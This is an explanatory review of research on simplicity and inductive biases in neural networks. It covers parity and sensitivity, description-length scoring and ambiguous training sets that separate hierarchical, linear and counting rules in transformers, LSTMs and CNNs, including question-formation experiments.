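Parity is among the simplest functions by the measure in the middle column, but it is the most complex by sensitivity, with twice the sensitivity of a typical function that has no pattern.

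Parity also counts as simple when complexity is measured with a compression algorithm. With the inputs in numerical order, parity's outputs begin 0110100110010110. Each time the list doubles in length, the new half is the existing list with its two halves swapped, so 0110 is followed by 1001, and 01101001 by 10010110. An algorithm that can copy earlier material therefore needs only about 20 pieces to reproduce all 1,024 outputs.

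Frequency and sensitivity agree here as measures of complexity. Any yes-or-no function can be written as a sum of parities over different sets of bits, each multiplied by a coefficient, and a parity over more bits has a higher frequency. If the function's outputs are +1 and −1, its average sensitivity equals the average number of bits in those sets, weighted by the squares of the coefficients. The parity of all ten bits has only one term, the one with the highest frequency.

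A function with numerical outputs can still be simple yet sensitive to small changes in its input. The line y = 100x changes more over a small step than the wave y = sin 10x, although the line is simpler by most standards. Chang and colleagues raise this problem for trained image models and instead measure how strongly a model responds to coarse variation in an image relative to fine detail. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a convolutional version of CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text, and varied the smoothness of the model's nonlinear functions. An earlier measure, based on total sensitivity, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32, while the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42. A researcher who used only the earlier measure would have concluded that the change had no effect on the model's preference for simplicity.

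### Why program length depends on the language

The ranking by program length has a weakness of its own. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, because a task that takes one instruction in one language may take many in another. The difference between any two general-purpose languages A and B has a limit:

|K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c

A program written in language B can run in language A with an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it. This adds the interpreter's length, which is the same for every function. The same argument works in the other direction, so the constant c is the length of the longer interpreter.

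Such a constant makes little difference for very complex functions, but it can determine which small functions count as simple. Any function of seven bits has a table of only 128 entries, so a program never needs to be much longer than 128 bits, the equivalent of 16 characters of text. Few interpreters are that short, so one could make almost any particular seven-bit function the simplest by choosing the language. The probabilities in the bound are just as sensitive to this choice, since a shift of 20 bits in K changes 2⁻ᴷ by a factor of about a million.

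The comparison between parity and the three-bit table also depends on the choice of language. The table needs only about 15 bits more information than parity, so a language that has table lookup but no addition could easily reverse their order. The order is harder to reverse in a larger example. With inputs of 1,000 bits, an arbitrary table on ten chosen bits needs about 1,100 bits of information and has a sensitivity of at most 10, while parity needs little more information than before and has a sensitivity of 1,000. Ranking the two functions by information and by sensitivity then gives opposite orders in any ordinary language.

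Lempel-Ziv complexity avoids the choice of language by fixing one compression method. It still depends on other conventions, such as the order in which the researchers list the inputs, though Valle Pérez and colleagues think any simple order gives nearly the same result. Their finding is therefore best read as showing that random networks prefer functions whose output lists compress well by that method.

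### Transformers and sensitivity

Two studies report that transformers are biased towards functions of low sensitivity. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2023), sampled random transformers and random LSTMs and found that the transformers leaned more towards such functions. When trained on yes-or-no functions, the transformers also learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did. Vasudeva and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2024), reported that trained transformers were less sensitive to random changes in the input than other trained architectures, on both images and text.

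Parity should then be especially hard for transformers, and Paren's results partly support this. When he gave the networks more training steps for larger datasets, transformers tolerated wrong labels better than multilayer perceptrons did, but their accuracy fell faster as the strings got longer. In another test, five short parities each predicted the label 60% of the time and one longer parity predicted it perfectly. When every training batch was new, so that the networks could not memorise examples, the perceptrons improved, while the transformers often did worse and failed to learn the long parity when it was complex. But his transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons and used a different learning rate and regularisation, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone.

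One of his results is hard to explain by low sensitivity. Both kinds of network perfectly learned a parity rule that depended on 8 bits of a 16-bit string, from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings. A function that memorised those examples and answered 0 to everything else would fit the training data equally well, with an average sensitivity below 2, compared with 8 for the parity rule. If low sensitivity were all that mattered, the networks should have preferred the memorising function. However, the parity rule has a much shorter description than a list of thousands of arbitrary-looking labels. A preference for short descriptions would therefore predict this result, although the training procedure may also have made the rule easier to reach.

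### Simplicity as ease of learning

Another approach lets the network itself determine what counts as simple. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects for the rule's imperfect predictions. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the expected cost for N examples is

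L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of bits wasted per example because the rule's predictions are imperfect. A crude rule with a low L is cheapest for small datasets. A more accurate rule becomes cheaper once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If the better rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per example, the switch should come at 2,000 examples.

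The researchers estimate L by training a network on growing portions of a dataset and testing it each time on the next examples. They add up how much worse these early predictions are than those of the fully trained network. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

They tested the theory on coloured images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Each image could also carry a watermark, which predicted the label well but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. The researchers measured the cost of each clue separately, by shuffling the others so that they carried no information, and used the results to predict the dataset size at which a network trained on all the clues would switch from one to another. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed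 sizes had a correlation of 0.976. With more data, networks switched from colour to the shape of the digit, or from shape to the watermark. The switches were more gradual than predicted, probably because a network can combine two clues.

This success comes with a loss of generality. Marty and colleagues note that L depends on the learner, since a network that starts with useful knowledge can learn a rule from fewer examples. The learner takes the place of the programming language, so a rule that is simple for one network may not be simple for another. The claim that a network prefers rules it learns quickly is also less surprising than the claim that it prefers short programs. It is still a real prediction, because the researchers measured each clue alone and then forecast how the network would choose between them.

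### The limits of sampling for large trained models

Random sampling works best when the network is small enough for researchers to list all its outputs and common functions turn up repeatedly. Neither condition holds for a realistic task. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a convolutional network to separate two groups of handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They estimated the probability that random weights would produce all the correct labels, and from it derived an upper limit of 13.4% on the expected error. The actual error was 2.3%. Working backwards from the limit gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶²⁰. This is far higher than the 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ probability of labelling every image correctly by coin toss, so the prior strongly favours the correct labels. But such networks are still too rare to find by sampling, so the researchers had to use a mathematical approximation based on infinitely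 wide networks.

Large language models are even further from this setting. They give probabilities for the next word fragment after any text, so researchers can't record a complete table of their outputs. Goldblum and colleagues sampled an untrained GPT-2, but generated only ten-symbol sequences. Once a model has acquired biases from pretraining, the untrained network's prior may be a poor guide to which rule the model will infer from a few new examples.

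Sampling random networks also does little to show which of two particular rules a network will learn. If random networks produce each rule less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ draws, neither will ever appear in a sample. A general tendency towards simplicity predicts the outcome only if every relevant measure of simplicity ranks the two rules the same way. To find out, researchers have to train the network on data that fit both rules.

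## Ambiguous training sets: how one added rule reversed a finding

Kharitonov and Chaabouni wanted to know whether networks prefer rules about nested structure or rules about position, so they built a training set that fits one rule of each kind. It contains four strings, each with one correct output symbol:

- aaaaaaaaa → a
- aaaabaaaa → b
- bbbbbbbbb → b
- bbbbabbbb → a

The hierarchical rule treats a string as nested matching pairs (first symbol with last, second with second-to-last) and outputs the symbol left over in the centre. The linear rule outputs the fifth symbol. All four strings have nine symbols, so the fifth symbol is also the central one and both rules fit. The rules can give different answers on shorter or longer strings.

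Kharitonov and Chaabouni concluded that transformers prefer the hierarchical rule. In *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Wilson and Frank (2023) repeated the experiment with one more candidate rule and found that transformers had no preference for the hierarchical rule.

### The original experiment and its scores

Each network had an encoder, which reads the input string, and a decoder, which produces the output. In the main experiments each part had a single layer. Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared a transformer, a convolutional network (CNN) and two LSTMs, one with attention and one without. They trained each from 100 random seeds, for 3,000 passes over the four strings. Training used heavy dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step. They then tested the networks on strings with two to six matching symbols on each side of the centre, such as aabaa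 and aaaaabaaaaa.

Their first score was the fraction of perfect agreement, the share of training runs in which every test answer matches a given rule. Of the 100 transformers, 69 gave the hierarchical answer every time, and none gave the linear answer every time. All 100 CNNs followed the linear rule. Among the LSTMs, only 30 of the runs with attention and 5 of those without gave the hierarchical answer every time, and none gave the linear answer every time.

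Under this score, a model that follows a rule on 19 of 20 strings counts the same as one that never follows it. Wilson and Frank later added the proportion of agreement, the share of one model's test answers that match a given rule, which would be 0.95 for the first model.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni dealt with near misses through description length, the number of bits or nats needed to transmit the data's outputs using the learner's own predictions. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have all the input strings and identical copies of the untrained network. Only the sender has the outputs. The procedure then runs as follows:

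1. The sender transmits the outputs for the four training strings, and both sides train their copies on them.
2. The sender transmits the answers that one candidate rule gives for the next few test strings. An efficient code makes an answer cheap to send if the network already thought it likely, and expensive if not.
3. Both sides retrain their copies from the original starting weights on everything sent so far, which keeps the copies identical, and return to step 2 until no strings are left.

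The total cost is

L = −Σₜ log pₜ₋₁(yₜ | xₜ) + c, summed from t = 2

where xₜ and yₜ are the inputs and outputs sent at step t, and pₜ₋₁ is the probability that the network gives those outputs after training on everything sent before. The constant c is the cost of the first transmission. It is the same for every rule, so the researchers subtract it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: an answer with a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.

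The researchers calculated L once with the hierarchical rule's answers and once with the linear rule's, and the lower figure indicates the preferred rule. For transformers, L was 4.84 nats with the hierarchical answers and 35.04 with the linear ones. For LSTMs without attention, the figures were 31.04 and 61.84, a clear hierarchical preference that the first score had barely shown. For CNNs, they were 202.64 and 0.00. Description length depends both on what a network answers before it sees any of the rule's test answers and on how fast it adopts the rule after seeing some. If the sender transmitted all the test answers in one block, only what the network answers before seeing any of them would affect L.

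The finding also seemed robust. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the networks' size, the preferred rule changed in only 3 of 136 settings across their tasks. Transformers that represented each symbol with 64 numbers instead of 16 followed the hierarchical rule in every run, as did a variant closer in design to language models. Without dropout, only 5% of transformers followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, but none switched to the linear rule.

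### The third rule

Wilson and Frank pointed out that the four training strings also fit a counting rule, which outputs the least frequent symbol that appears in the string. The table shows what each rule outputs for one training string and four possible test strings.

| String | Hierarchical (centre) | Linear (fifth) | Counting (rarest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaaabaaaa (training) | b | b | b |
| aabaa | b | a | b |
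| aaaaabaaaaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |
| aaaab | a | b | b |

In the original test strings, the odd symbol, if there was one, was always in the centre, so the hierarchical and counting rules gave the same answer for every string. A better scoring method would not have distinguished them, because rules with identical answers have the same fraction of perfect agreement and the same description length. The robustness checks could not distinguish them either, since they changed the networks and their training but kept the same kind of test string.

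No single string can separate all three rules, because there are only two possible answers, a and b. The strings aabaa and abaaa together separate them. The hierarchical rule gives b for the first and a for the second, the linear rule gives a for both, and the counting rule gives b for both.

Wilson and Frank put the odd symbol in every position, in strings of three to seven symbols. Not every rule applies to every string, since some strings have no central symbol or no fifth symbol. They kept the original architectures and settings and again trained 100 networks of each kind. The table compares the fractions of perfect agreement in the two studies.

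| Network | Original test: hierarchical | Original test: linear | New test: hierarchical | New test: linear | New test: counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| CNN | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM without attention | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new transformers followed the counting rule in 79 runs and the hierarchical rule in none. The obvious interpretation is that the original transformers had also been counting, and that no one could have detected this from the original strings.

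Only a narrow version of the original claim about transformers still holds. When the odd symbol is in the centre, they tend to output it rather than the fifth symbol. This doesn't show that they generally prefer the hierarchical rule to the linear one. In aaaab and aaaabaa, the odd symbol is fifth, so the counting rule gives b, as the linear rule does, while the hierarchical rule gives a. An evaluator who considered only the original two rules, but happened to test transformers on strings like these, would have concluded that they prefer the linear rule.

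The claim about LSTMs held up better, although the original evidence for it was weaker. Wilson and Frank looked separately at strings for which the hierarchical and linear rules give different answers. The median LSTM gave the hierarchical answer for 87.5% of these without attention and 75% with it. Their definition of the test set gives eight such strings, four with the odd symbol in the centre and four with it in fifth place. A learner that only counted would give the hierarchical answer for half of them, so counting alone can't explain the LSTMs' preference.

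The objection to the first study also applies to the second. The rule "output the symbol that occurs an odd number of times" also fits all four training strings, and it gives the same answer as the counting rule for every odd-length string in the new test set. Wilson and Frank didn't consider this rule, but their next experiments provide some evidence against it.

### Attempts to produce a hierarchical preference

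Large pretrained transformers do well on tests of nested sentence structure, so Wilson and Frank made three changes to test whether richer training data would give their small transformers a hierarchical preference.

They first varied the length. The new training set had 40 mirrored strings of 3 to 11 symbols, which ruled out the linear rule because the centre symbol was no longer always fifth. Whenever a string contained both symbols, the rarer one was in the centre, so the hierarchical and counting rules still fit. In the test strings the more frequent symbol was in the centre, as in abbba, where the hierarchical answer is b and the counting answer is a. All 100 transformers followed the counting rule perfectly. The transformers can't have been choosing the symbol that occurs an odd number of times, since in abbba that is b. CNNs and LSTMs also tended to follow the counting rule, though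 no run did so perfectly.

The second change made short strings more common, as they are when a recursive process generates them. If the process adds another layer with probability p and otherwise stops, the probability of k extra layers is pᵏ(1 − p). With p = 1/2, half the strings have no extra layer, a quarter have one, and an eighth have two. CNNs and LSTMs now leaned towards the hierarchical rule, the LSTMs more clearly, but 95 of the 100 transformers still followed the counting rule perfectly.

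Finally, Wilson and Frank marked the nesting with brackets, so that babab became [b[a[b]a]b]. This also creates a shortcut, because only the central symbol sits directly between an opening and a closing bracket. CNNs now gave the central symbol in every test answer in 74% of runs with the first set of lengths and 55% with the second. Wilson and Frank suspect that the CNNs used the shortcut. The LSTMs' preferences hardly changed. The transformers still leaned towards counting, but the share of runs that counted perfectly fell from 100% to 70% with the first set of lengths and from 95% to 18% with the second. Wilson and Frank describe the preference as only somewhat weaker, but the drop with the second set is large, even if none of the other runs became perfectly hierarchical.

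A plausible reason for the transformers' preference is that attention computes weighted averages. If a layer gives every position the same weight, its output reflects the share of a's in the string, which is enough to identify the rarer symbol. Finding the centre, by contrast, requires comparing distances from both ends.

If this is right, deeper transformers might behave differently, because later layers can work on the results of earlier ones. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained three-layer transformers, but tested them on strings that can't distinguish the hierarchical rule from counting. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared a similar pair of rules at several depths. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses, using a million examples. Each training string was either properly nested,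 like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, like ((). A counting rule, which accepts a string if the two numbers are equal, fits these data. So does a hierarchical rule, which also requires that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The string )( distinguishes them, because only the counting rule accepts it.

No one-layer transformer learned the hierarchical rule. Networks with two or three layers learned either the hierarchical rule or the counting rule, depending on the random seed and the training settings, and two-layer networks learned the hierarchical rule more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers and the hierarchical rule more common in those with two. The counting preference that Wilson and Frank found may therefore be a property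 of very shallow transformers.

Li and colleagues also found that some one-layer networks trained without weight decay accepted a test string whenever it began with an opening parenthesis, a rule that fits only part of the training data. The networks did not follow this rule on strings like those in training, where it would have wrongly accepted half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only for familiar kinds of input. The researchers noticed the rule because they grouped the models by their whole pattern of answers, which can reveal a rule that nobody anticipated.

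### Composition and the size of the test set

Wilson and Frank also repeated a task that tests composition, which means combining known parts in new ways. Each input symbol has its own output symbol, so a gives A and b gives B. The modifier "thrice" triples the output, so "thrice a" gives AAA. In the original version, the training data contained 40 symbols on their own and M of them with the modifier, where M was 6, 24 or 36. The test used the modifier with the remaining symbols. If a is one of these, a network that composes outputs AAA for "thrice a", while one that has memorised the single symbols and ignores the modifier outputs A.

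Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that as M grew, CNNs became more compositional and Transformers memorised more. The share of CNN runs that were perfectly compositional was 0% for M = 6, 13% for M = 24 and 75% for M = 36. For the same values of M, 0%, 35% and 82% of Transformer runs perfectly followed the memorising rule.

But a larger M also meant a smaller test, with 34, 16 and 4 items respectively. Suppose that, whatever M is, a network has a 90% chance of composing on each item, independently of the others. It would compose on every item in 3% of runs with 34 items, 19% with 16 and 66% with 4. These figures are close to the CNNs' results, even though the network's preference does not change.

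Description length is a better guide here, because both rules have the same test items for any given M. For CNNs, the memorising answers had the shorter description length at M = 6 (30 nats, compared with 132 for the compositional answers), but the compositional answers had the shorter one at M = 24 (14 nats, compared with 85), so at least part of the change was real.

Wilson and Frank removed the confound by using 100 symbols and testing every network on symbols 50 to 100, regardless of M. They also classified the answers by 22 templates instead of two. For example, BBB means the same wrong symbol three times, and ABB means the right symbol followed by a wrong one twice. Only 3 of the 300 CNNs gave answers that all fitted one template, two with BBB and one with AAA, and no LSTM or transformer did.

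These low numbers are not strong evidence of inconsistency. With about 50 test items, a network that fits a template 98% of the time would be perfect in only about a third of runs. The proportions of answers are more informative:

- CNNs gave AAA more often than any other type of answer when M was large.
- LSTMs mostly answered BBB when M was 6 and gave more ABB answers as M grew.
- Transformers gave A and a single wrong symbol about equally often when M was 6. With larger M, BBB became about as common as A.

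When M was 6, about a fifth of the transformers' answers ran to the maximum of 200 symbols, a length neither original rule would produce. On average, at least 97% of the wrong symbols were ones the network had seen with "thrice" in training.

Wilson and Frank count ABB as compositional because the output contains the right symbol and has the length that the modifier requires. This is generous, since the networks did not settle on a particular B. If only A and AAA count, their results mostly agree with the original ones. Transformers and LSTMs gave A more often than AAA, and CNNs with enough examples gave AAA more often. The original study ranked the two rules correctly, but for LSTMs and transformers, other answers were often at least as common as either A or AAA.

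Network size may matter more than this suggests. In the original study's checks, no LSTM that represented each symbol with 16 numbers was perfectly compositional at M = 36, while 95% of those that used 64 numbers were. Transformers that used 256 numbers were biased toward the compositional rule, as measured by description length, though only 10% of runs followed it perfectly. Wilson and Frank kept the original architectures, so some of the odd answers may be due to the small representations.

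### Two ways to withhold "jump"

The same networks can compose if the training data contain suitable examples. Wilson and Frank showed this with SCAN, a dataset by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni that pairs simplified English commands with the actions a robot should take. For example, "jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP.

In Lake and Baroni's split of the data, the training set contains "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appear in every kind of command. The test set consists of the longer commands with "jump". Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that CNNs got between 14% and 36% of these commands right, depending on the width of their filters, and that LSTMs and transformers got almost none. Measured by description length, however, every network was biased towards the compositional answers over a memorising rule that always outputs a single JUMP. For transformers, the description length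 was 7,300 nats for the compositional answers and 23,700 for the memorising rule.

Wilson and Frank obtained similar accuracies on this split and then made another. Its training data included "jump" in many longer commands, but not in any where "twice" or "thrice" applied to it, and the test consisted of those missing commands. All the architectures now got most of the test right. A network that has seen "jump" only in isolation may have learned that the word always stands alone, which also fits its training data.

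Unexpectedly, the networks tended to do worse on commands that contained "jump twice" or "jump thrice" than on commands such as "jump opposite right twice", which have a more complex structure. Wilson and Frank attribute this to the training data, in which "jump twice" and "jump thrice" were the only permitted pairs of neighbouring words that never appeared. If so, the networks were sensitive to which words occur next to each other, a property that has nothing to do with the meaning of the commands. Wilson and Frank acknowledge that explaining the gap between the two splits in the same way is more speculative.

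### Three tests of counting

Researchers use "counting" for different abilities. In another of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks, Count-or-Memorization, the networks were trained on a single example, a string of a's paired with an equally long string of b's, and then tested on strings with up to ten more or fewer a's. A network that counts will produce as many b's as there are a's, while one that memorises will always repeat the output it was trained on. More than 97% of transformers and 90% of CNNs memorised perfectly, whether the example had 10, 20, 30 or 40 symbols. When the example had 40 symbols, 99% of LSTMs with attention and all of those without it counted perfectly. When it had 10, no LSTMs did, and both kinds were biased toward memorising.

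In a related task, the output string is twice as long as the input, so the example is ambiguous in the same way as f(3) = 6, which fits both "add 3" and "double it". LSTMs without attention inferred "add 10" in 95% of runs when the input had 10 a's, but "double it" in 94% of runs when it had 20. The preferred rule depended on the input's length, even within one architecture and one task.

In these tests, LSTMs count but transformers don't. Wilson and Frank's test gives the opposite order because its task is different. The model has to name the rarer of two symbols, which requires only comparing how common they are, and the answer is always a single symbol.

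The third test requires a network to output a running total after each item. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (ICLR 2025), Chang and Bisk (2024) trained networks on sequences of up to 50 items and tested them on sequences of up to 100. A network can't output "73" if it has never seen the word, so some training sequences began from a higher number. After a starting number of 60, for example, the first item counts as 61 and the next as 62. The network thus learned all the number words up to 100 without having to count more than 50 items in training.

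Chang and Bisk also tested two variations. In modular counting, the network outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 10. In selective counting, the sequence mixes ten different symbols, and the network outputs how many times the current symbol has occurred. The table gives the accuracy of four-layer transformers at positions beyond the training length, for five ways of representing position.

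| Position information | Running total | Modular counting | Selective counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 12% | 100% |
| Sine waves | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned for each position | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotary (attention depends on distance) | 99% | 12% | 53% |
| A single number | 84% | 12% | 98% |

The rotary method works best for the running total and worst for selective counting. Chang and Bisk think this is because the method favours nearby symbols, while selective counting requires attention to matching symbols wherever they occur. Whether a transformer can count therefore depends on its position encoding, which designers can change.

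Even with rotary positions, the same kind of network failed to keep a running total when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. In their slides, Chang and Bisk attribute the difficulty to unfamiliar quantities, because it persisted after they trained the networks on all the relevant positions and number words. One-layer LSTMs succeeded at every version of the task.

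These accuracies are also optimistic, because Chang and Bisk report the best of five seeds, at the point in training where it did best on the test. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a network can learn a rule, but it doesn't show which rule the network usually learns. Fractions of perfect agreement over 100 seeds do measure that, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

### Keeping track of a state

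Keeping a running total is an example of state tracking, which means updating a record as new information arrives. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) asked how much data networks need to learn state tracking when the test sequences are at most as long as the training sequences. The networks had to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by m, which is parity when m = 2. The researchers searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The search took more than 200,000 training runs.

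When the networks saw only the final answer, a one-layer LSTM learned parity for lists of up to 20 numbers from 64 examples. A six-layer transformer needed 549 examples for lists of up to 10 and never learned the task for lists of up to 20. When the networks had to write out all the partial sums after reading the whole list, the transformer needed 744 examples for lists of up to 20, and the LSTM needed 13,400. The LSTM needed only 2 examples when it gave each partial sum immediately after the corresponding number. A comparison that used only one of these formats could have favoured either architecture, depending on the format.

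The researchers also measured whether a network reuses what it learns about one length for other lengths. They added up the examples needed to train a separate network for each length and divided the total by the number needed to train one network on all lengths:

κ = Σₙ Nₙ / N_joint

If κ is above 1, learning one length helps with the others. For transformers, κ was around 1 or lower in every format. It was 0.28 when the transformers wrote out partial sums after the list, so a single network needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate networks together. For LSTMs, κ was well above 1 in the formats that suited them. Networks with a high κ also tended to succeed on sequences twice as long as any in training, while the transformers were at chance level.

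Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call an induction bias, a tendency to update the state one step at a time. An LSTM has to store whatever it needs from the past in its memory, which favors learning one update and repeating it. A transformer can access the whole sequence and learn a different method for each length.

Their results are consistent with those of Chang and Bisk, whose transformers kept giving the correct remainder well beyond the training length. In Chang and Bisk's modular task, every item was the same, so the remainder depended only on the distance from the start of the sequence. Transformers with suitable position information could calculate it without keeping a running total. In a list of arbitrary numbers, the remainder also depends on the numbers themselves, so position isn't enough.

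### From tiny experiments to large models

Small experiments like these let researchers list the candidate rules and check them against every test string, which nobody can do for a model trained on the web. But Wilson and Frank warn that a network trained on so few examples may pick up accidental properties of the data. They also note that they used only one optimiser and that others might lead to different biases.

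Two later studies suggest that the variety of the training data can determine which rule a transformer learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a training set that fits both a shortcut based on position and a rule based on content. It proves that, under a simplified training procedure, the transformer avoids the shortcut if the distances in the training sequences are varied enough. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), the researchers trained models on data in which particular tokens (the units of text that a model reads) always had the same roles, so a model could learn either the general rule or which tokens had which roles. When the researchers reversed the roles in the test, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with a larger vocabulary succeeded.

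Wilson and Frank's original training set has only four strings, all the same length and made from two symbols. Their result is good evidence against the claim that transformers in general have a hierarchical bias. It is much weaker evidence that large models have a counting bias, because those models have more layers and learn from far more varied data.

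## Question formation: how training choices change the verdict

The best-known test for a hierarchical preference uses English sentences instead of strings of a's and b's. A network learns to turn statements into yes-or-no questions by moving an auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, so "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?" Some statements have two auxiliaries:

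- "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?"
- "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

The linear rule moves the first auxiliary to the front of the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work for the sentence about the dogs, because its main auxiliary comes first. In the sentence about singing, the clause "who doesn't sing" comes before the main auxiliary, so the linear rule moves "doesn't" and produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

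The test comes from a debate about children, who follow the hierarchical rule from an early age although they rarely hear sentences that rule out the linear one. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must therefore be born knowing that language has phrase structure, which is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. A network trained from scratch has no inborn grammar, so if it prefers the hierarchical rule after seeing only questions that fit both rules, the preference must have another source.

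Most of the experiments use a dataset by Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen, which has 100,000 training examples (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*). Half of the examples pair a statement with its question. In these, any relative clause (such as "that do wait") follows the object, so both rules fit. In the other half, the network only has to copy a statement, and some of these statements have a relative clause after the subject. A marker word indicates whether the network should form a question or copy the statement.

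In the test, the network turns statements with a relative clause on the subject into questions. Its score is the share of questions that begin with the main auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires. Always following that rule scores 100%, and always following the linear rule scores 0%. The dataset has four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't), so guessing gives 25%.

### Three studies, two verdicts

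McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, compared recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time, with networks whose structure follows the sentence's syntax tree. Only the tree-structured networks consistently generalised hierarchically, and they received the correct tree as part of their input. Petty and Frank (2021) then tested transformers and gave their conclusion in the title, *Transformers Generalize Linearly*.

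Murty and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. They kept training transformers long after the networks had reached perfect accuracy on the training task, and the networks began to follow the hierarchical rule. The researchers called this structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new examples of the same kind right. In structural grokking, the network already gets such examples right, and its answers to unfamiliar kinds of sentence change late in training. A researcher who stopped training once the network mastered the task would have reported a linear preference.

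Ahuja and colleagues noticed that Murty and colleagues had used a different training objective from the earlier work, as well as training their transformers for longer. Nobody had remarked on the change of objective, and it had been natural to conclude that the earlier transformers had not trained for long enough.

### Which words count towards the loss

The earlier studies used sequence-to-sequence training, in which an encoder reads the statement and a decoder learns to produce the question. Murty and colleagues trained their networks as language models, which learn to predict every word of the statement and the question in turn. With punctuation and the marker word, the example about the dogs has 21 items, and the language model's loss is

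L = −Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to 21

where sᵢ is the i-th item. The sequence-to-sequence loss has only the last ten terms, those for the question.

Ahuja and colleagues compared these two objectives with three others. Prefix language modelling uses the same kind of network as language modelling but counts only the output towards the loss. In classification, the network names only the correct auxiliary, and in cloze completion it fills in blanks where auxiliaries could go. The researchers trained transformers on five tasks: forming questions in English, forming questions in German, turning active sentences into passive ones, changing past tense to present, and choosing between singular and plural verbs. The training data for each task fit both a linear and a hierarchical rule. They trained most networks for 300,000 steps and used five random seeds per setting.

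Almost all the networks were close to perfect on familiar kinds of sentence, but only language modelling gave high scores on the separating test items in all five tasks. Its scores averaged about 76% for English questions and for tense, and close to 100% for German questions and passives. Neither long training nor changes to the networks' depth, width or number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer) produced similarly high scores with the other objectives.

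The main exception was prefix language modelling. With 12 layers, its five runs on English questions averaged 60% and three were perfect, so the other two must have scored about zero. On German questions and passives, some prefix models did as well as the language models. Predicting the input statement therefore helps but isn't always necessary.

Ahuja and colleagues also revisited recurrent networks, training a two-layer GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, on English questions. It generalised hierarchically when trained as a language model but not when trained sequence-to-sequence. So the 2020 verdict on recurrent networks depended on the training objective too.

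In the tense task, a network must put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, which here means choosing between "swims" and "swim". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "zebra", and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". Sequence-to-sequence transformers scored about as well as language models on this task. But the subject of the main verb is always the first noun in this dataset, so a network could get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun. The counting rule had caused a similar problem for Kharitonov and Chaabouni.

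The researchers suspected that the sequence-to-sequence transformers were doing this, and looked for evidence inside the networks. A simple classifier recovered each word's grammatical category with 99% accuracy from the language model's final layer, but with only 50% accuracy from the sequence-to-sequence model's. A measure of how closely a network's computation follows a tree rose during training for the language model but stayed low for the sequence-to-sequence model. This evidence is indirect, since neither measure shows which rule a network uses to choose a verb. For the simpler agreement task, the researchers checked more directly by scoring every verb in the sentence, including verbs whose subject is not the first noun. Always agreeing with the first noun would give 33% accuracy, and the language models did much better.

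### Were the data the same?

Murty et al. and Ahuja et al. used the same question-formation dataset as the 2020 study but a different training method. The training objective determines which parts of the data a network has to learn. In the statement "My walrus who does see the dogs does move", a language model has to predict the second "does", which is singular because of "walrus" even though "dogs" is nearer. A sequence-to-sequence network receives the whole statement as input and doesn't have to predict it. If the task is to copy the statement, the network only has to repeat the words in order.

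Training on the copying examples therefore pushes a language model to learn which noun belongs to which verb, much more than training on the question examples alone. The training set is still ambiguous, because a network could copy statements correctly and form questions with the linear rule. But a network that has learned phrase structure to predict statements can also use it for questions.

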